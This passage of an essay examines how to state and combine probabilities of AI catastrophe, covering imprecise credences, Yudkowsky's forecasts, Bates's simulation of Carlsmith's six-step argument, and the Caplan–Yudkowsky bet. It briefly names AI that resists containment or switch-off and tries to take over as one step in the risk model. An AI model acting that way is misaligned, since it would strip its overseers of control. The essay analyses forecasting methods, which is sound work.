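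A speaker can be more informative by giving a range of probabilities than by withholding a number. Philosophers call a belief expressed as a range an imprecise credence. A person with such a belief can act whenever the same choice is best at every probability in the range. Budescu and colleagues recommended printing a range beside each verbal description of probability and narrowing the range when the evidence was better.

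But someone whose range is 5% to 60% still can't decide whether to take the precaution that costs 100, which is worth taking only above 10%. She could always act on the highest number, but then anyone with a frightening enough story could raise that number and control what she does. If she uses the average instead, she is back to a single number.

New evidence may not help her much. Suppose she finds evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a disaster as if it won't. Her range moves from 5%–60% to about 34%–94%. Equally strong evidence against a disaster would move it to about 0.5%–13%. In both cases, the odds at the top of the range are still nearly 30 times the odds at the bottom. To bring the two ends together, she needs a reason to reject one of the views that produced them.

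A forecaster can also say what would happen under some condition. In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan complained that Yudkowsky had called a rapid rise in AI's abilities a "possibility", and asked for an unconditional probability with a time frame. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities mattered, but said that nobody had good knowledge of the timing. He said that if he were forced to infer his beliefs from his actions, he seemed to be planning for AI in 8 to 40 years. He admitted that this was partly because he could do very little in less than eight, so the range reflected what he thought he could affect as well as what he expected.

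Yudkowsky was more definite about a conditional forecast. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life were still going on as usual two years after an AI could match people at everything that can be tested in an hour's conversation. Readers can check this forecast once its condition is met, but they have to guess from "pretty shocked" how unlikely he thought that outcome was. Kent had made fun of a similar phrase, "I'd drop dead of surprise if", and asked how much of the unexpected it takes to make someone's heart fail.

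Conditional probabilities can also mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose governments regulate AI only after a terrifying accident. Disaster might then be more common in futures with regulation than in futures without it, even if regulation always reduces the risk, just as people in hospitals are more likely to die than people at home. A minister needs to know what effect regulating AI now would have, which is harder to estimate than how often regulation and disaster occur together.

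### Bates's spread of risks

To find the whole spread of possible risks, Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe, based on Carlsmith's argument. The steps included AI being hard to make safe and people being unable to contain it. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which, for each step, picked one person's answer at random and then multiplied the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher.

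So many results are low because one low answer sharply reduces the product, and no high answer can make up for it. If each of the six steps has a 60% chance, the product is about 5%. If one step has a 10% chance, the product falls below 1%, and raising another step to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, which gives low numbers much more weight than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 40% is about 20%, but their geometric mean is 2%. Bates described the results as worlds we might be living in, so the ordinary average is the right one to use. Some forecasters use geometric means, but to combine different people's opinions about one event. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, so it can't be 1.6%. Bates accepted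 that the ordinary average was much higher, perhaps around 15%.

The simulations also treat the steps as unrelated, which Bates acknowledged as a serious weakness. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each 90%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, with an average of 25%. If each person's answers stay together, the products are 1% and 81%, with an average of 41%. Mixing therefore makes the risk look lower and hides how strongly the two people disagree. Because six steps might be too many, Bates also tried combining them into four, and the geometric mean hardly changed.

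The spread can change what people should do even if the average stays the same. Suppose the precaution costs 100 and removes all the risk of losing 1,000. If the risk is definitely 15%, the precaution is worth 150, so buying it gives a gain of 50. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 29%, the average is still 15%, but someone who could find out which it is would buy the precaution only if it is 29%, for an average gain of 95. That person should pay up to 45 for the information, while someone who is sure the risk is 15% should pay nothing.

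Bates therefore advised funders to spend more on finding out whether the world is a dangerous one, and thought the best single question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. That advice is good, and it doesn't depend on the 1.6%. Bates also thought that funders didn't need to care whether the risk was 1% or 10% while there were still cheap and effective ways to reduce it. The method's weakness is that the spread rests on 42 people's guesses and looks much more solid than it is.

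### Betting on the end of the world

Betting makes people pay for careless odds, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030.

This bet is effectively a loan, though it looks like even odds. Doubling your money in 13 years takes interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2%, he would have owed about $129 at the end. Taking Caplan's money would beat that only if Yudkowsky thought there was less than a 65% chance of repaying the $200, which means more than a 35% chance of doom by 2030. If a bank would have charged him 6%, the bet was a good deal even if he was certain the world would survive. So we can't work out anyone's p(doom) from a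 bet like this without knowing what other loans they could get.

The pessimist also has to spend the money before the world ends, so a bet is worth little to someone who already has more than she can use. Larger stakes would reveal more, but the optimist would worry about getting his money back. People can avoid these problems by betting on earlier events, such as an AI's score on a test, but those bets mostly show how fast they expect AI to improve, not whether they expect it to kill anyone.

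### Rules instead of odds

Yudkowsky suggested debating a general rule for the collider instead of the odds. People would collect past cases, look for a rule that would have handled them well, and apply it to the new case. Safety rules often work like this. After the *Titanic* sank, governments agreed that passenger ships should carry lifeboats for everyone on board, so no captain has to calculate the chance of sinking before sailing. A similar rule for AI might forbid companies from releasing a system they can't switch off.

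But someone still has to decide which cases a rule covers and how strict it should be. Past cases support light rules if superhuman AI is like other software and much heavier ones if it's like a new weapon, so people end up arguing over which comparison is right instead of over the odds. Rules work best when following them requires little sacrifice, as with the lifeboat rule. A ban on building superhuman AI would require a large one, so people would reasonably ask how likely the disaster was.

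### Who pays

A researcher usually benefits from withholding a number. She can often do her own work well without one. If she gives one, she risks looking foolish, and she gives other people something to check, as Anissimov wanted. Kent thought analysts liked phrases such as "serious possibility" because they seemed definite while relieving the writer of responsibility.

Donors lose more when a forecaster withholds a number. Shulman's comparisons with asteroid defense needed only rough orders of magnitude, but a donor who hears only that there is "a real risk" doesn't have even that, and may give to whichever cause has the most moving story. A donor who hears an invented number instead may trust it too much and give less to other causes.

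Officials who don't get a number from careful people may get one from someone else. According to Kent, when analysts said that something was impossible to estimate, officials would reply that they needed the figure for planning and would otherwise have to ask people who knew far less. But Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an official who bases an expensive policy on an invented number can't justify the policy to the people who have to obey it.

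The public suffers most when officials misjudge the danger. If officials underestimate it, people may die, and if they overestimate it, people may wait years for a cure that AI could have helped to find. Members of the public are also the least able to ask what a speaker meant. The head of policy planning could ask Kent about "serious possibility" within days, but someone who reads in a newspaper that AI poses "a serious risk" has to guess what the phrase means.
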